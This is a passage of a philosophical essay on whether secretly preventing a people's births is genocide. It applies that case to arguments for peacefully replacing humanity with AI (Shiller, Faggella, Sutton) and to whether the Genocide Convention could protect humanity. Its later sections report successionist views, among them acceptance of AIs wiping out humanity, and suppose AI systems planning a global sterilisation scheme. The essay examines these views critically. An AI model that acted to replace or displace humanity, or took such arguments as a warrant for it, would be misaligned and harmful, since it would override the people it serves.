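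Samuel Scheffler's *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures published in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), offers a good argument that such interests matter even to people who never learn what has happened to them. Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. He borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which the whole human race has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more children will be born. Scheffler conjectures that the people who remained would lose confidence in much of what they do. Cancer research would have few future patients to help, and traditions would have no one to carry them on. Even reading a novel or eating a good meal might lose some of its point.

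Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon and nobody treats this as a global emergency, yet we would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe. He argues that in some respects it matters more to us that strangers come into existence than that we and the people we love survive. He accepts that the last generation's distress would partly be fear of growing old with no one to look after them, but he doesn't believe they would face the end calmly if they could count on robots to care for them.

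These are guesses about how people would react, as Scheffler admits, and a novel is weak evidence for them. His argument about false belief matters more for the secret drug. Suppose people have lost heart because there will be no future generations, and someone offers them a pill that will make them believe there will be. Scheffler thinks we would not regard the pill as equal to getting the future back. We would feel better after taking it, but we would be mistaken about what our activities were worth. If he is right, we want there to be successors, and believing in them is a poor substitute. The 10,000 are in much the same position as people who have taken the pill.

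Scheffler's infertility case does not apply directly to the 10,000, because the rest of humanity carries on. A cancer researcher among them will still help future patients, and a novelist may still have readers in translation. His claim about particular groups does apply. He says that for some people, the survival of their nation or community is nearly as important as the survival of their loved ones, partly because it lets them imagine a future in which they would still be socially at home. He also thinks it implausible that projects meant to keep a community or tradition alive would be just as valuable if it were about to disappear.

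A woman might spend thirty years compiling a dictionary so that the people's children will speak the language properly. If there are no children, her work has failed in its main purpose, whether or not she ever finds out. Linguists may be grateful for the dictionary, but she did not write it for them. Her grief, however, depends on what she knows. She cannot mourn the people's end without knowing about it, or resent the officials who caused it without knowing that they did.

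The harm varies greatly from one member to another. Friendship and relief from pain matter as much as before, and a person whose work for the community comes to nothing may still have a very good life because of everything else in it. Some members will hardly care about the group at all. Mohammed Abed's 2006 article *Clarifying the Concept of Genocide* addresses part of this problem by focusing on groups whose culture shapes most of their members' lives and that are hard to leave. Members of such a group can hardly do well if the group does badly. This helps explain why destroying a chess club would not be genocide, but it does not cover members who have drifted away from a group of this kind.

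Luban (2018), in *Group Rights, Group Intentions, and the Value of Groups*, points out that if groups are valuable only because they matter to their members, a group loses value as its members assimilate. A government could therefore spend two generations weakening a people's attachment to its traditions and then make its members infertile. By this measure, the second step would do less harm because the first had succeeded. A defender of Card can answer that the first step was already part of the crime, since it attacked the same relationships. This answer works only if the government forced people to assimilate. If they had lost interest on their own, the harm to living members would be smaller.

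A virus could harm the members as much as the drug, but it would wrong nobody. Bill Wringe argues in *Collective Action and the Peculiar Evil of Genocide* (2006) that genocide is morally distinctive because of its perpetrators, since many genocides are collective acts that express a collective evil will. This explains why the drug seems so much worse than the virus. But it does not settle who the victims are, because an evil will can be directed at a group as well as at its members.

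### The group itself

The judges in the Akayesu case held that the victim of genocide "is the group itself and not only the individual", as quoted by Crimes of War, a website on the laws of war. The General Assembly had implied something similar in 1946 by comparing genocide with homicide.

In that sentence, the judges may only have been explaining that a perpetrator chooses victims because they belong to the group, so the attack on each person is also an attack on the group. Courts can say this without holding that groups have experiences or interests of their own. They also treat companies as victims of fraud, and nobody takes this to mean that companies have feelings.

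Others make the stronger claim that the group loses something beyond what its members lose. Karen Kovach, in *Genocide and the Moral Agency of Ethnic Groups*, argues that a response to genocide is morally adequate only if it acknowledges that groups act, and that others act upon them, in morally significant ways. The philosopher Berel Lang, whose 2016 book Luban reviews, argues that the clauses on births and on transferring children, which require no killing, make sense only if the Convention exists mainly to protect groups.

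That is an overstatement, since forced sterilisation and the abduction of a child would be serious crimes against individuals even if nobody belonged to any group. Lang's argument does support the weaker conclusion that it is hard to explain why the drafters listed these acts with killing without some reference to the group.

May denies that there is any such extra loss. He is a nominalist about groups, meaning he thinks they do not exist apart from their members. In *Nominalism and the Constituents of Groups*, he remarks that hardly anyone believes a term such as "Armenians" refers to something independent of individual Armenians. In his view, a group can still have a structure of relationships, publicly recognised by members and outsiders, that someone can destroy, but any harm must ultimately fall on individuals. In *Harm to a Group Itself* (2010), another chapter of the same book, May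 finds it problematic to say that the group is harmed, or that humanity is. He thinks loss to the members is a better explanation, though not a fully satisfying one, and this makes him doubt that genocide is the worst of all crimes.

A malicious neighbour who destroys a marriage wrongs the spouses by destroying something they had together. The marriage can be destroyed even though it does not exist apart from them, but this does not show that it is a third victim, so the example fails as an objection to May.

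In his review of May's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas turns this into a dilemma. On what he calls the collective conception, a group is valuable for what it does for its members, such as giving them services and an identity. If they drift into other groups that do this equally well, nothing is lost. On the corporate conception, the group has a value of its own, because its existence makes something available in the world. Only the corporate conception lets us say that destroying the group is *itself* the wrong. But it also suggests that members may do wrong by leaving, and that some groups may be worth less than others, or nothing.

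Kukathas concludes that mass killing is what matters morally, not the destruction of groups. The case of the 10,000 is difficult for him because nobody kills anyone. He can say that the officials wronged 10,000 people, and he can also count whatever living members lose. But if mass killing is what makes genocide so grave, ending this people is hardly graver than sterilising the 10,000 strangers, and many will find that hard to accept.

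Luban offers a way to avoid the worst consequences of the corporate conception. He argues that a group's right to exist is only a right that others not persecute it or try to destroy it. The right gives the group no claim on members who want to leave, or on the state for support if the group is dwindling. The pagan religions of Greece and Rome died largely by attrition, though Christian persecution hastened their end, and nobody had a duty to keep worshipping Zeus. Luban thinks this right explains little, because if it is mainly a right not to suffer genocide, saying that genocide violates it is nearly a tautology. He prefers to ask what groups are worth to their members and to others.

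He also thinks that defenders of the concept of genocide must answer a more political worry. In 1945 Leopold Kohr, an Austrian intellectual, warned Lemkin that making groups the main beneficiaries of international law meant adopting the "biological thinking" that had led to antisemitism. The worry is especially serious for the prevention of births, because treating children as replacements that a people needs is uncomfortably close to the thinking of officials who count a people's children to limit its numbers.

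To test whether the group matters in its own right, suppose that none of the 10,000 cares about the group any longer, that their lives would go equally well in any other, and that this will never change. The government still gives them the drug to end the people. It wrongs them by interfering with their bodies and denying them children. Someone who accepts the corporate conception must say that it also wrongs the group, but this is hard to believe with much confidence, because most of the harm to the group seems to disappear along with its members' attachment to it. The Akayesu sentence is therefore more convincing as a rule about whom the perpetrator attacks than as a claim that the group itself suffers.

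### Humankind

In 1946 the General Assembly also condemned genocide because it deprives the world of what a group would have gone on to contribute, which makes humankind a victim too. Two years earlier, Lemkin had given examples of such contributions, crediting the Poles with Copernicus, Chopin and Curie. Greenawalt finds it curious that May does not discuss this reason, since it figured prominently in the drafting. The loss to humankind also helps explain why the Convention protects the kinds of groups that people usually associate with distinct cultural traditions.

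The rest of the world suffers this loss even if it never hears of the group. If the 10,000 know how to use plants that no one else has studied, everyone else loses the chance to learn those uses when they die. The government could reduce the loss by recording every song and story before the last member died, but an archive could not supply the *future* contributions that Lemkin had in mind.

This argument still seems to value peoples by their output, so that destroying a people that had produced no Chopin would be a lesser crime. It also credits nations with what individuals did. Marie Curie made her discoveries in Paris, and a gifted child of the 10,000 might have flourished in many cultures. Greenawalt mentions a related criticism, that the argument depends on a reductive view of identity from nineteenth-century German romanticism.

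Arendt's account avoids the ranking. As Luban explains, she thought genocide attacks "human diversity as such", without which words like "mankind" would have no meaning, whatever the victims had contributed. She added that after the Holocaust no people could feel reasonably sure of its continued existence without the protection of international law. Other peoples can feel this insecurity only if they learn what happened to the 10,000. But they are in more danger even if they never learn of it, because a government has discovered that it can end a people without anyone noticing. *On the Harm of Genocide* (Kucharski, 2017) gives another reason to value diversity, which is that no single culture has expressed everything about how human beings can live well, so losing one removes a way for people to understand themselves.

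May's doubt applies here too. If "humankind" means all the individuals outside the group, the loss to each is tiny, since a farmer in Peru who has never heard of the 10,000 will hardly be worse off without them. If it means something more than those individuals, it is an even larger abstraction than the group. Damage to the rest of the world therefore seems too slight to be the main wrong the officials commit. It better explains why a crime against one people should concern outsiders, a question Luban takes from the writer Michael Ignatieff.

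### The children never born

Without the drug, about 10,000 more people would have been born during the eighty years in which the group dies out. It is hard to say who these people are, which is a problem for the claim that they have lost more than anyone because they have lost their whole lives.

Which child a couple has depends on which sperm meets which egg, and therefore on small accidents of timing. When the officials act, it is not yet settled which 10,000 people would have existed. Scheffler says that future people in general have "no determinate identities". Even if someone could list them, it would be hard to show that they were harmed. We normally harm people by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the never-born have no lives to compare with the ones they might have had.

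In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit explored a related puzzle, which he called the non-identity problem. If the drug wore off after a year, the children conceived afterwards would be different people from those the same parents would have had without it. If the year without births had also led the authorities to close village schools, these children would get a worse education. They could not complain that the drug had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Yet the officials still seem to have done something wrong. If even these children, who exist and are worse educated, struggle to show that the drug harmed them, the never-born have an even weaker case.

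Some philosophers reply that existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. It might follow that the officials withheld a benefit, but there is still nobody they withheld it from. And if failing to create a happy person wronged that person, couples would commit the same wrong whenever they used contraception. It is more plausible that a world with fewer good lives is worse, though not worse *for* anyone who never lives. People who accept this can regret the missing 10,000 without counting them as victims.

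The embryos in the Gaza fertility clinic are a partial exception. Fertilisation had already settled their genetic identity, so anyone who believes that an embryo is a person, or already has a person's interests, can count them as 4,000 further victims of the shell. Even on that view, the drug has no victims of this kind, because it works before conception.

### If everyone had agreed

Now suppose that every member knows what the drug will do and chooses, without any pressure, to take it. The people still ends, as it did when the drug's effect was kept secret.

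| Possible victim | Must members find out about the secret drug for this harm to occur? | What changes if all freely agree |
|---|---|---|
| People whose bodies the drug alters | No | The wrong disappears |
| People denied children | No, though they notice that they are childless | The wrong disappears, though some may have regrets |
| Living members who lose the group's future | For grief, yes; for the failure of their projects, no | Some of the loss remains, but they have accepted it |
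| The group itself, if it can suffer harm | No | The group still ends, but nobody has attacked it |
| Humankind | No, though outsiders must learn of it to feel less secure | The lost contributions remain, but the threat to other peoples goes |
| The children never born | No, because nobody exists to suffer harm | Nothing |

When the members of a people agree to have no children, the result can harm people without wronging them. The last speaker of the language may be lonely at 80, even though she agreed to this at 30, and the world loses whatever the people would have created. But it is hard to find anyone whom the members have treated unjustly. Luban's narrow right gives the group no claim against its own members, and outsiders have no right to the songs a people would have created if its members had wanted children. Anyone who holds that the group is wronged even in this case must accept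 that its members owe it children, which is a serious drawback of the corporate conception.

Agreement provides another argument against counting the never-born as victims. If the missing children had a claim to be born, their would-be parents could not waive it, because nobody can waive someone else's claim. The voluntary ending would then wrong the children exactly as much as the secret one. Few people believe this. Most see an enormous difference between the two cases, and it lies in what the officials did to the living.

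Such complete agreement would be hard to reach. If the group's births have been steady, about 2,250 of the 10,000 are under 18, and young children cannot understand what they would be giving up. Their parents could hardly agree for them, because no child's welfare requires her to be infertile. The adults could take the drug themselves, but complete agreement would have to wait until the children were old enough to decide, and some of them might want families.

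A majority could not decide for everyone either. Suppose that 9,900 members choose to have no children and 100 refuse. The 100 lose most of their possible marriage partners and the community where they hoped to raise a family. Their loss may be nearly as great as that of the people whom officials secretly drugged, but the others have only made decisions about their own lives. If the 9,900 instead put the drug in the 100's food, they would wrong them just as the officials wronged their victims.

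## Whether the rule counts against a peaceful end of humanity

If all 10,000 members of the imagined people had taken the drug knowingly and freely, it would be hard to name anyone they had treated unjustly. Defenders of peaceful succession would like to make the same claim about all eight billion of us.

### Shiller's proposal

The most careful defence is Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. It assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, so that they can be conscious, fall in love and write novels. It also assumes that we will be able to leave out our failings, such as cruelty and the decay of old age. Shiller admits that the claim about consciousness is controversial and does not try to settle it.

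Shiller then argues from a judgement most people share, that it would be wrong to heat the planet for our own profit and leave later generations much worse off, even though those people would not have existed had we chosen otherwise. He sees no good reason to accept this but reject its counterpart, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if different beings will then exist. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, so he concludes that if they could support artificial beings with far better lives than ours, we should devote them to those beings and engineer our own extinction.

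Shiller does not mean that anyone should be forced into this replacement, or should commit suicide. Humanity could end by generational replacement, or by a "gradual petering out" in which each generation is much smaller than the one before. The last people need not be lonely, because their artificial progeny would keep them company. Shiller would not bar anyone from having natural children, and he leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or only the decent thing to do.

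More recent successionists tend to say less about how humanity would end. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025, where Daniel Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asked whether AI might carry it further. A researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived. He said that AIs have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

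*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people but accept that digital species might replace us. Others seem less concerned about how humanity is replaced. A *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, reports that when Richard Sutton was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) predicts, but does not recommend, that any displacement would probably be gradual and nonviolent.

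### The argument in four steps

Successionists rarely set out the full argument for thinking that a gentle ending wrongs nobody, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing people wrongs them, because it takes away the rest of their lives.
2. Failing to create someone wrongs no one, because there is nobody who misses out.
3. If humanity ends only because no more children are born, nobody kills anyone, and the only missing lives are ones that never begin.
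4. So a humanity that ends for lack of births wrongs no one.

Some philosophers reject step 2. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue that possible future people might have a claim to come into existence, even under moral theories whose defenders assume they don't. But the case in which all 10,000 agreed suggests the never-born are not victims, so it seems better to grant step 2.

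Shiller cannot consistently infer from step 4 that such an ending would be in no way wrong. He thinks it is wrong to overheat the world even when the people affected would not have existed without the overheating, so he accepts that an act can be wrong without wronging any particular person.

### The law as a counterexample

The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 4. The same reasoning would imply that a government that secretly makes a people infertile wrongs nobody, since it kills no one and the missing children are not victims. Yet the delegates of 1948 put preventing births under the same crime as killing, and almost everyone who considers the case of the secret drug agrees that the officials do a serious wrong.

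An argument must be flawed if it implies that those officials did nothing wrong. Showing that an act kills no one and wrongs no children is therefore not enough to show that it is permissible. The argument for a peaceful end of humanity also needs the premise that no living person is wronged while humanity comes to an end. Shiller tries to supply this premise by ruling out force and requiring that existing people lose little.

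This result does not show that peaceful succession would be wrong. A successionist may also doubt, for five main reasons, that a rule about genocide is relevant to a humanity that quietly stops having children.

### Whether coercion explains the wrong

Article II(d) concerns *imposed* measures, whereas peaceful succession is supposed to be voluntary. The International Law Commission excluded voluntary birth control from the article. On this view, the rule bans forcing people not to have children and has no bearing on people who don't want any.

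Coercion cannot be the whole explanation, because the government that drugs 10,000 strangers coerces as many individuals as the one that drugs a whole people of 10,000, and only the second commits genocide. Ending the people makes the crime worse, but seems to do so only when someone has already wronged its members. Similarly, an intent to steal makes breaking into a house worse but does not turn an invited guest into a burglar. So the objection succeeds for an ending that everyone freely chooses, and Article II(d) does not count against it.

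The reply does show that "everyone" has to mean more than a very large majority. Suppose that 99 per cent of a generation of four billion people choose to have no children. The remaining 40 million have three children per woman, so the next generation numbers 60 million. If their descendants keep having families of that size, each generation is 50 per cent larger than the last, and after about ten more generations, or three centuries, a generation again numbers four billion.

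The decline would continue if enough of the descendants also refused to have children. But people raised in a world where only enthusiasts had families may well want families themselves. Humanity therefore ends by choice only if the minority most reluctant to stop having children also chooses to stop, generation after generation. A planner who wanted a reliable ending would be tempted to pressure that minority, and the rule against imposing measures to prevent births would then become relevant again.

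### Whether hostility explains the wrong

It may seem unfair to compare Shiller with people who commit genocide. They usually have contempt for their victims, whereas he wants future lives to go as well as possible.

But genocide requires the aim of destroying a group, and a perpetrator can have that aim without hating anyone. Suppose the government in the example bears the 10,000 no ill will. The 10,000 are often sick, their valleys are poor farmland, and officials calculate that other people with better methods could live much better there. The officials give them the drug for the sake of those future inhabitants. They still intend to end the people, as a means to something they consider better, and their kindness to strangers hardly seems to excuse them. The wrong is still grave, though hatred would make it uglier.

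These officials' reasoning is similar to Shiller's, with two important differences. They act without consent, and the gap in well-being between two human peoples is small compared with the gap he imagines between us and artificial minds. Outside help might also close the gap between the peoples. Suppose instead that the officials put nothing in the food and only tell the 10,000 that the decent thing would be to have no children and leave the valleys to people who would enjoy them more. This would not be genocide, but it would be an appalling thing to tell a people, even if the officials' calculations were correct.

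The LessWrong post *Alignment and Succession* holds that people may continue their lineage even if someone has "proved" that another arrangement would be better. A commenter replied that the founders of AI companies could claim the same licence to ignore arguments against their own plans. That would be a good reply to a licence to do whatever one wants, but it is less convincing against a permission to go on having children, because continuing one family does not in itself end another.

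Shiller compares our attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own race or sex. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying that some people in AI regard a preference for humans over machines as a kind of mental infection. Preferring one's own kind is a bad reason for treating others cruelly, but the 10,000 can refuse to make way for their neighbours without thinking themselves better than them.

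### When every people ends together

A government that ends one people treats it as less worthy to continue than the rest. If every people stopped having children at once, none would be treated as less worthy than the others, and no other group would take over their homes. This difference has some moral weight, because discrimination is part of what makes genocide so offensive. Whether humanity counts as a protected group is a separate legal question.

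Suppose the officials give the drug to one people, then to a second, and so on until they have reached every people on earth. Giving it to the last people does not make the first any better off. The first are still infertile, and the couples among them who wanted children still have none. If the officials wronged them at the start, sterilising everyone else can hardly have put that right.

When a single people ends, one consolation is that outsiders can still use what it leaves behind, but no human being is left to do so when all peoples end together. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of humanity, because survivors could eventually rebuild. For much the same reason, preventing all births would be far worse than preventing 99 per cent of them.

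AI succession would also leave someone to inherit what humans leave behind. At least in plans like Shiller's, which justify the replacement on the grounds that the successors would have better lives, the AI systems would be treated as worth continuing and human beings would not. Such a plan singles out no human group, but it ranks humanity as a whole below its replacements.

### A treaty that left things out

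The Convention is also an awkward source of moral evidence, because its terms were shaped by bargaining and may reflect what governments were willing to sign in 1948 more than what is right or wrong. Delegates dropped political groups late in the drafting, partly so that more governments would ratify it. The final text also omits the destruction of culture.

This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from what the Convention leaves out. Nobody should infer from its omission of political groups that exterminating the members of a political party is acceptable. The objection is weaker against conclusions drawn from what the Convention includes, because bargaining between rivals tends to remove clauses that some of them dislike, and the clause on births survived with no votes against it.

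Even so, the delegates may have agreed so readily because they were not thinking of their own governments. In 1948 Sweden and many American states had laws that allowed doctors to sterilise people, often poor or disabled, without meaningful consent. Officials in those places probably did not think the clause applied to them. The delegates had no reason to consider a voluntary end to humanity, so their votes are no evidence on that question.

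But the counterexample depends on our own judgement that secretly ending a people is gravely wrong, not on the delegates' authority. The treaty also shows that many governments that disagreed about much else reached a similar judgement before anyone was arguing about AI. A reader who thought the secret drug harmless could reasonably find the vote unpersuasive.

### Births and extermination

The Nazis prevented births while they were murdering millions. The drafters might therefore have listed birth prevention because it often accompanies killing, much as police treat the purchase of certain chemicals as a warning sign of bomb-making. If that were the reason, the clause would have little bearing on a case without killing.

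The drafting record supports a different explanation, since the Secretariat's experts and Poland's delegate had treated preventing births as itself a way of destroying a group. The treaty's structure also supports this explanation. Article III deals with conspiracy, attempt and incitement, which are punishable even if nobody has yet carried out a genocidal act. If preventing births were only a warning sign, it would fit better there, but the delegates put it in Article II, beside killing.

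The objection is right that courts have mostly relied on killings to prove intent. But killings can be evidence of a wrong without being what makes the act wrong. If the officials had been recorded explaining the purpose of the secret drug, the recording would prove their intent even if nobody had died, and most of us would think them guilty of something very close to mass murder.

### Finneron-Burns and Frick on a voluntary ending

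None of these replies applies to the case in which everyone, including the last reluctant minority, freely decides to have no children. The philosophers Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, writing in 2017, disagree about whether that would be wrong, though both assume that possible people have no claim to be born.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, make existing people suffer or die, and cause them psychological trauma. She assesses these reasons using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The objection must come from a person and be based on how the principle would affect people in that position. Since people who never exist cannot object and civilisation is not a person,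 only the suffering or death of existing people and their trauma remain as reasons.

On this view, the secret drug is plainly wrong, since anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to make them infertile without asking. A wholly voluntary extinction that harmed no one against their will would not be wrong. So Finneron-Burns accepts something close to the successionist's four steps, once the missing premise about the living is added. Her account also fits the word "imposing" in the rule very well. It less easily explains why ending a people is worse than sterilising 10,000 strangers, because people who never learn that their group is ending are not traumatised by it. She could perhaps reply that such people have reason to object to the failure of their life's work, even if they never hear of it.

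Frick also argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is a fitting response to that value. He denies that we should keep humanity going in order to produce as many happy lives as possible. Someone who claimed to treasure an ancient forest but did not care whether it was still there next year would not really treasure it. In the same way, people who saw humanity's value would have a reason to want it to last, even if its end wronged nobody.

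So Frick can accept step 4 and still regret a voluntary ending, or think it a mistake. His view leaves open how strong the reason is. It can hardly be strong enough to justify forcing women to bear children, since that would wrong them in much the same way as forced sterilisation does. It also doesn't seem to oblige any particular couple to have a child while others are having plenty. It applies to people collectively, and they could act on it by making parenthood easier for those who want it.

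Shiller and Frick therefore agree that an outcome can matter morally even if it is worse for no one in particular. They disagree about whether something better could take humanity's place. Sigal Samuel, the Vox reporter at the symposium, objects to the whole comparison, arguing that value is always value *to* someone and that we are valuable to ourselves. That is a good answer to anyone who judges humanity from a cosmic point of view. But on her view, humanity has no value once the last people have stopped caring about its future, which is the case on which Frick and Finneron-Burns disagree.

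### Changing one feature at a time

The table compares endings caused by a secret drug with endings that everyone freely chooses. In the first row, "hostile" describes whoever wants the people to end. In the voluntary case, this might be a government that wants to be rid of a people and honestly persuades them to have no children.

| Who ends, and how | Imposed by a secret drug | Freely chosen by everyone |
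|---|---|---|
| One people, from hostility | Gravely wrong | The members wrong no one, though the persuader acts from a vile motive |
| One people, from benevolence | Gravely wrong | The members wrong no one |
| All of humanity, with no successor | Gravely wrong, and a greater loss | Finneron-Burns: not wrong. Frick: there is a reason against it |
| All of humanity, replaced by AI | Gravely wrong, though the loss may be smaller | Finneron-Burns: not wrong. Frick: it depends on what the successors carry on |

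The largest difference is between the columns, which separate imposed measures from free choices. A benevolent motive, a universal scope or a brilliant successor may change how bad an imposed measure is, but none of them makes it permissible. When people freely choose to stop having children, the motive matters much less, because they are exercising their own right. For anyone who agrees with Frick, it then matters whether the choice ends one people or all of humanity, and what comes after.

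A real case may fit more than one column. Some people might choose freely while others give in to pressure, and the two groups then need separate verdicts. The officials wrong those who gave in, even if the rest would have had no children anyway.

### Whether a successor makes good the loss

AI successors could restore some of what the living lose. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly by providing an afterlife in Scheffler's sense, meaning that human-like lives would continue after we die. The woman who spent thirty years on a dictionary might reasonably feel that she had not wasted her work if she knew that artificial minds would speak her language and write poems in it. But this would not make up for the loss to the couple next door, who wanted a child and could not have one because of the drug.

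Whether humanity would have ended depends on what the word means. Finneron-Burns's later article *‘Humanity’* argues that the term is less clear than it seems, and that whether we should prevent extinction often depends on what we value about human beings. Someone who mainly values reasoning and art might regard sufficiently capable AI systems as continuing humanity, while someone who values our particular bodies, families and history would not. Even the first person might reconsider if the systems turned out to have no experiences, because then no one would enjoy the art. So Shiller's first assumption matters to Frick's question as well as to his own.

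It also matters whether the successor is a reason for ending humanity or a response to an ending that is coming anyway. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if extinction were almost inevitable, but rejects choosing such a successor over our actual descendants because it would be better. This distinction seems right even for those who expect the machines to have wonderful lives. A last generation made infertile by a natural disease does nothing wrong by leaving its libraries to AI, but if officials caused the infertility so that AI could have the libraries, the bequest would be part of the officials' crime.

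In reply to the objection that humanity adds to the world's diversity, Shiller suggests a compromise in which we keep a token number of people in small communities and devote nearly all resources to artificial minds. This would satisfy much of Frick's concern, because humanity would survive, and people who wanted children could live in those communities and have them. But if members had three children per woman, a community of 10,000 could grow to more than half a million in about three centuries. Unless members were content with about two children per woman, somebody would have to limit their births or give up some of the resources meant for the machines.

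## Whether the law protects humanity as a whole, and whom it could hold responsible

Suppose the officials who secretly made one people infertile put the same drug into every country's water supply. They would wrong eight billion people instead of 10,000, but they would be harder to convict of genocide. The Convention protects national, ethnical, racial and religious groups, and humanity is not obviously any of these. If AI systems had planned and carried out the scheme, a prosecutor might also struggle to find anyone to put on trial. No court has considered either problem.

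### How courts identify a protected group

The Convention does not define the four kinds of group, so judges have had to. In the Akayesu case, the Rwanda tribunal held that members of a national group share a citizenship, members of an ethnic group a language or culture, members of a religious group a faith or form of worship, and members of a racial group inherited physical traits often associated with a region. The Tutsi hardly fitted any of these definitions, since they spoke the same language as the Hutu and mostly went to the same churches. The judges relied instead on evidence that Rwandans treated the Tutsi as a distinct people and that the state recorded the distinction on everyone's identity card.

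Courts have since considered both outward facts of this kind and the perpetrators' beliefs. According to a judgment that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the Yugoslavia tribunal looked at whether perpetrators had stigmatised a group for its *perceived* national, ethnical, racial or religious characteristics, but also used objective criteria. Johari points out that the Rutaganda judges refused to rely on perception alone, because the Convention's drafters had relatively stable and permanent groups in mind. If perception were enough, a murderer could bring a group under the Convention merely by imagining it. A state also cannot remove a people's protection by denying that the people exists. Myanmar treated the Rohingya as foreigners, but the ICJ explicitly recognised them as a protected group in its first order in the case, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect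 Rohingya from Genocide*.

In its case against Serbia, Bosnia described the victims as the "non-Serb" population. Serbia objected that this meant everyone in the country except the Serbs, and the International Court of Justice (2007) agreed that a protected group could not be defined that way. A group needs positive characteristics of its own, so identifying one is "a matter of who those people are, not who they are not". The court pointed out that the drafters had chosen carefully which groups to include, and could not have done so if a group could be defined by who was not in it. It therefore considered only whether anyone had intended to destroy the Bosnian Muslims.

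This rule does not by itself exclude humanity, because "human beings" describes the group positively, unlike "everyone who is not a machine." If the Convention does not protect humanity, the reason must be that humanity is the wrong kind of group.

### Humanity as a race or a nation

People do speak of the human race, and AI makes the phrase more meaningful than it was in 1948, when there was no other kind of intelligent being to compare us with. The Akayesu judges also suggested that the drafters wanted to protect *any* stable and permanent group, even one outside the four listed kinds. Humanity is about as stable as a group can be, and its members cannot leave it.

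The text and history of the Convention count heavily against reading it to protect humanity as a whole. Later judges have mostly kept to the four kinds of group it lists, which are national, ethnical, racial and religious. The International Court of Justice has described the Convention's object as safeguarding the existence of "certain human groups", which suggests groups within humanity. The last genocidal act on the Convention's list, transferring a group's children to another group, would be impossible if the group included every child on earth. Humanity also has no common citizenship that would make it a national group. Article 22 of the International Criminal Court's statute requires its judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, and a court that called humanity a race would be inventing a crime.

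### Every people at once

A prosecutor could instead bring charges over particular groups. Anyone who ends all births also ends the Danes, the Uyghurs and the Catholics, and each of these is plainly a protected group. In the case of Milomir Stakić, who had run the Bosnian town of Prijedor during the war, the Yugoslavia tribunal allowed for several victim groups, provided that the judges considered the elements of genocide for each group separately. The prosecutor could even charge the officials only with destroying the Danes.

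The difficulty is that perpetrators must aim to destroy a group "as such". The officials who drugged the world's water did not choose anyone for being Danish. The prosecutor might reply that humanity consists of its peoples, so the Danes had to disappear for the plan to work, much as an invader may have to destroy a people to take its land. But the plan required only that individual Danes have no children. If every Dane had become culturally and legally Swedish a year earlier, the officials would have drugged the same people in the same way. The officials therefore only foresaw the end of the Danes as a people, and most courts require more than foresight.

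The argument is much stronger if the planner is targeting the groups themselves. He might want to eliminate every nation and religion because he believes they cause wars, or he might single out communities that refuse to stop having children. Some of the communities with the largest families today, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, are religious. A planner who sterilised the Amish because their faith would lead them to keep having children would be choosing them by their religion and trying to end them as a community. There would be a strong case for calling that genocide, even if it were one step in a plan to end humanity.

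The Convention thus protects the last communities that hold out more than it protects humanity as a whole. This is odd, because adding victims can take a crime outside the definition of genocide. The drafters probably wrote it this way because they had seen governments single out particular peoples and leave their own alone.

### Changing the treaty or using national law

States could revise the Convention to add "humanity" to its list of protected groups. Under Article XVI, any party can request a revision, and the General Assembly then decides how to respond. But states have never changed the Convention's definition of genocide, and they copied it almost word for word when they founded the International Criminal Court in 1998. A revision would normally bind only the states that accepted it.

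Some national laws already protect more groups. The French penal code covers any group that the perpetrator defines by an "arbitrary criterion", as long as there is a concerted plan. Being human does not seem to be such a criterion, because an arbitrary criterion separates some people from others for no good reason, and all people are human. Canada's statute covers any "identifiable group", but the act must also be genocide under customary international law, the rules that states accept as binding without a treaty.

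National judges have sometimes interpreted genocide broadly. Schabas's *Genocide and the International Court of Justice* discusses Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb whom German courts convicted on the view that destroying a group can include destroying it as a social unit. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2007 that the German courts could interpret genocide this way, although the Yugoslavia tribunal had limited it to physical or biological destruction. But the German courts widened only the meaning of "destroy", since the Bosnian Muslims were undisputedly a protected group. A parliament that wanted to protect humanity as a whole would do better to say so in a statute than to rely on judges, though the statute would be useful only against people the state could bring to trial.

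### Proposals for a crime of ending humanity

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a convention that would make "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, a crime separate from genocide and crimes against humanity. It argues that the convention is urgent because emerging technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could allow many states and private groups to cause human extinction by themselves.

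In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes a crime of "postericide", committed by intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She mentions AI among the technologies that could cause this. Someone could be guilty even if humanity never came near extinction, just as a drunk driver is guilty even if he hits no one. The conduct need only create or worsen what she calls an extinction mechanism, a process that will end the species if it continues.

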